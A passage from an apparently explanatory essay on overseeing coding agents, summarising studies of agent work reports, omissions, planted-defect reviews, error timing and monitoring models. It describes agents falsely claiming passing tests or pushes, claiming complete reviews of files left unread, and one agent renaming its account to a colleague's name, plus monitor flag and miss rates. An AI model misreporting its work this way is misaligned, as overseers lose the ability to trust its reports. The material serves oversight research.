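The median was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log slightly better than the plan when agents followed their plans, and to match the plan better when agents departed from it.

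Part of this correlation may come from the formulas. If the agent in the example had also executed something, divergence would fall from a third to zero and repair from 0.5 to zero, even with the same plan and report. Because the log affects both measures, they would probably rise together to some extent even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed the result, but this adjustment doesn't account for which types of action the log contains. Pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session could show how much of the correlation comes from the formulas.

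### "All tests pass"

In one session, the agent claimed "All tests pass", but the log contains no test run, only file reads and searches through the text of the tests. Another agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contains no push. A reviewer could quickly check either claim against the log, which is an independent record.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count such claims automatically by using a language model to judge whether the log supported each one. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. Only 55 matched the human coder's, and the model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the coder found unsupported. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of claims were unsupported. A product that used this model to mark supported claims would have wrongly marked more than half of the unsupported ones.

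Later work on the same collection of sessions had more success. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also tested two automatic checks using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model found 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them, and 87% when it compared each claim with the record, guided by a list of common problems. In the second check, 91% of its alarms were correct. The two projects used different models and different claims, so the improvement over the failed check can't be attributed to any one cause. But the difference between the two GPT-6 Astra results suggests that the procedure matters a great deal.

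Some of the false claims came with real evidence. One agent ran 225 tests and all of them passed, but it pushed its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that it should start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Printing the test log under these claims would have made them more convincing. The reviewer needed to see where the agent had pushed the work in the first case, and what the test had left out in the second.

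### Questions answered from three records

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader could learn from the reports, whether or not they mention each action. The researchers gave agents 37 real software problems, each in four stages: investigate, write a fix, test it and assess the remaining risks. A language model extracted facts from the full record, such as a failed command or a remaining risk, and turned them into questions. The same model then answered 4,799 questions using different versions of the record, with half credit for a partly correct answer.

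The reading times below are rough estimates that assume six characters per word and 240 words a minute. A person would probably skim some parts of a log and spend longer on others.

| Material | Mean length in characters | Score | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% | 2 min |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% | 5 min |
| Full terminal scrollback | 25,477 | 73.6% | 18 min |
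| Full record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% | 75 min |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% | 116 min |

The scrollback is everything the terminal displayed, with some long outputs collapsed or cut off. Compared with the reports, it added about 19,000 characters and raised the score by 21.5 points. The remaining 142,000 characters of the full record added another 19 points. A reviewer with 20 minutes would do well to read the scrollback, but might miss an error whose evidence is in a collapsed output. In the shop run, for example, the order file would probably be collapsed.

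These scores come from a language model that had all of the material in its input. A person with the same scrollback might get bored and skip the important line. The model also had the question, which is a large hint, since asking why a command failed reveals that it failed. The agent itself scored 93.6% when asked the questions, so a user could have learned nearly everything by asking, but only if they had thought of the questions.

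The omissions from the reports vary in importance. While working on Django, a framework for building websites, one agent realised that its fix could cause a server error for some users who changed their password and then visited the site from another device. The site should have logged them out instead. The agent didn't explain this in its reports, and a reviewer would want to know. In another run, the agent temporarily undid its changes to compare test results, hit an error before any test ran, restored the changes and successfully repeated the comparison. Its reports left out the failed attempt, which probably made no difference to the final code.

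Xu and colleagues used two language models to select the questions that would matter to a supervisor, though people might have chosen differently. On the questions that both models marked as relevant, the full record still scored 36 points higher than the reports, so trivial details can't account for the whole difference. The difference was 35 points at the last stage of the 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed the fix, so it wasn't confined to failed work.

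### Mentions and supporting detail

An agent's report can mention an event without giving readers the information they need. Two people examined 195 facts that the model had failed to recover from the reports. One estimated that 55% of the missing information concerned events that the reports mentioned in too little detail, and the other estimated 59%. In one report, the agent said it had tested with a fake version of a database program, but didn't identify the two scripts it had written or explain what each one tested.

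The researchers then took 99 such cases and added either another mention of the event or supporting detail from the record to the reports. The extra mention barely changed the score (−0.2 points). Supporting detail raised it by 18.9 points compared with the extra mention. This gain overstates what a real system could achieve, because the program that picked the details had access to the correct answers. In 11 cases the added text overlapped heavily with the answer, and without those cases the gain was 13.8 points.

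A designer shortening a trace should therefore be wary of replacing evidence with a description of it. In the shop run, the line that lists all three order statuses is evidence, and it is hardly longer than "checked the order statuses", which only mentions the check.

Reports can improve without getting longer. When a model rewrote the agents' reports using the full record, keeping the total length about the same, the score rose from 67% to 75% on the stages tested. Telling the model to target the kinds of information that reports usually lack did not improve the score over an ordinary rewrite.

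### Omitted actions and hidden errors

An omission of 91% means that a report leaves out 91% of the agent's actions, which may or may not include the signs of an error. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions, and the only sign of trouble is one failed test. If the report covers three actions, including the failed test, its omission is 95%, but a reader can still learn of the problem. The reader couldn't learn of it from a report that covers only 30 routine actions, even though the omission is lower, at 50%.

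Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted code that the agent had written. Such changes are a crude sign of error, because developers change code for many reasons, but the small difference suggests that omission is a weak indicator of which runs need attention.

Researchers can count errors directly only if they know where the errors are. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in collections of files and asked agents to review the files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The table groups the runs by what the agent did and what it disclosed.

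| Run | Planted defects missed by the agent |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Left files unread and didn't disclose it | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Left files unread but claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, partly because many of their runs involved reviewing mathematical proofs, where defects were harder to find. But their users knew the review was incomplete. An admission such as "I did not open 12 of the 40 files" adds only one claim to a report and could change what the user does next.

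A fifth of all the missed defects were in runs where the agent had read something from every file, so complete coverage gives limited reassurance. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line unique to it. An agent could therefore meet this standard without seeing the defect. An interface that showed which files the agent had opened would let reviewers catch false claims of a complete review, but it would show no problem with these runs.

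### Where errors enter long runs

Errors tend to occur early in a run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents in a terminal. Half of the runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7, were past recovery by about step 12, and showed the first visible sign of trouble only around step 16. The agents used models from 2025, and newer agents may fail later or recover more often.

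*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In the typical run, the error entered 18% of the way through, and another two thirds of the run passed before the symptom, which the paper defines as the failing output or the end of the run. That definition makes a long gap likely whenever an error enters early, so the results of Zhao and colleagues are better evidence that errors stay hidden.

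Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw only the last 80 turns would miss the early error and see only an agent waiting. To understand why no reply came, the reviewer would have to see the renamed account or the recipient of the message.

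In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error first appeared, as in the shop run. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs and never mentioned it in 41. An agent that overlooks evidence while working is unlikely to include it in a summary afterwards, so the summary may leave out evidence the reviewer needs. A language model annotated the runs, and the paper gives no figures for its agreement with human annotators, so these counts are less certain than those for the terminal runs.

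### Who decides what is extraneous

The simplest option is to have the agent write the summary. The agent has the full record and can describe most of it when asked, but it chooses what to include based on its understanding of the task. In the shop run, it treated "refunded" as covering every refund, so it had no reason to mention another status. A longer summary might add detail about the edit and still omit the other status.

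A second model can look for problems in the record itself. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench to test models in this role. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The model sees the session up to the objection and must identify the decision the user should have checked, citing the entries that show it.

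The researchers compared the raw session with a version organised by a fixed rule. A program groups each request with the actions and replies that followed it, and keeps a reference to the source of every entry. The second model then selects what the user should verify. All eight models tested did better with the organised version, citing at least one correct entry in 37% to 61% of cases, compared with 34% to 55% for the raw session. This is a promising way to choose what to show, because the reviewer gets the original entries together with the model's explanation. But even the best models cited no correct entries in about four out of ten cases.

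Long transcripts are harder for models too. Across three of the models, the average share of raw sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. The organised version raised the share for the longest third by 11 points. Length affects some models much more than others. In an experiment in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitoring models were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones.

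Sun and colleagues examined the cases in which three of the models failed to identify the decision, and found that all the relevant entries had been in the model's input. Folding less therefore wouldn't have fixed these failures. The models misjudged the evidence they had, much like the programmers who missed silent defects in code on their screens. If an interface shows the reviewer only what such a model selects, the model's misjudgement also hides the evidence from the reviewer.

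A model can avoid some misses by flagging more, but the reviewer then has more to check. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with a decision worth raising, but also 84% of those without one. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. Reviewers relying on Luna would have to check nearly every session, while those relying on GLM-5.3 would not be alerted to almost half of the decisions worth raising. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether people catch more errors with either model.

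A fixed rule doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of the task. An interface could always show edits, failed commands and the exact output of the last test run. In the shop run, this rule would collapse the order file, since nothing in it failed or changed. A better rule might take each piece of quoted text in an edit and show every line in the transcript that contains it. The edit uses "refunded", so the reviewer would see the line with all three statuses.

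That rule works only because of how somebody wrote the order file. If each status had its own line and the third were "returned_by_staff", the search would miss it. In a large project, a common word could also match hundreds of lines. But a team can find and correct the rule's failures by testing it on old transcripts, and an agent's confident wording doesn't affect the rule's results.

Reviewers can also choose what to read by opening steps, searching or asking the agent. They may know things that aren't in the transcript. Someone who has worked in the shop and remembers that employees enter some refunds by hand might search for "staff" and find the third status within seconds. Folding the order file would barely hinder this reviewer, but a reviewer without that knowledge would probably never see the line.
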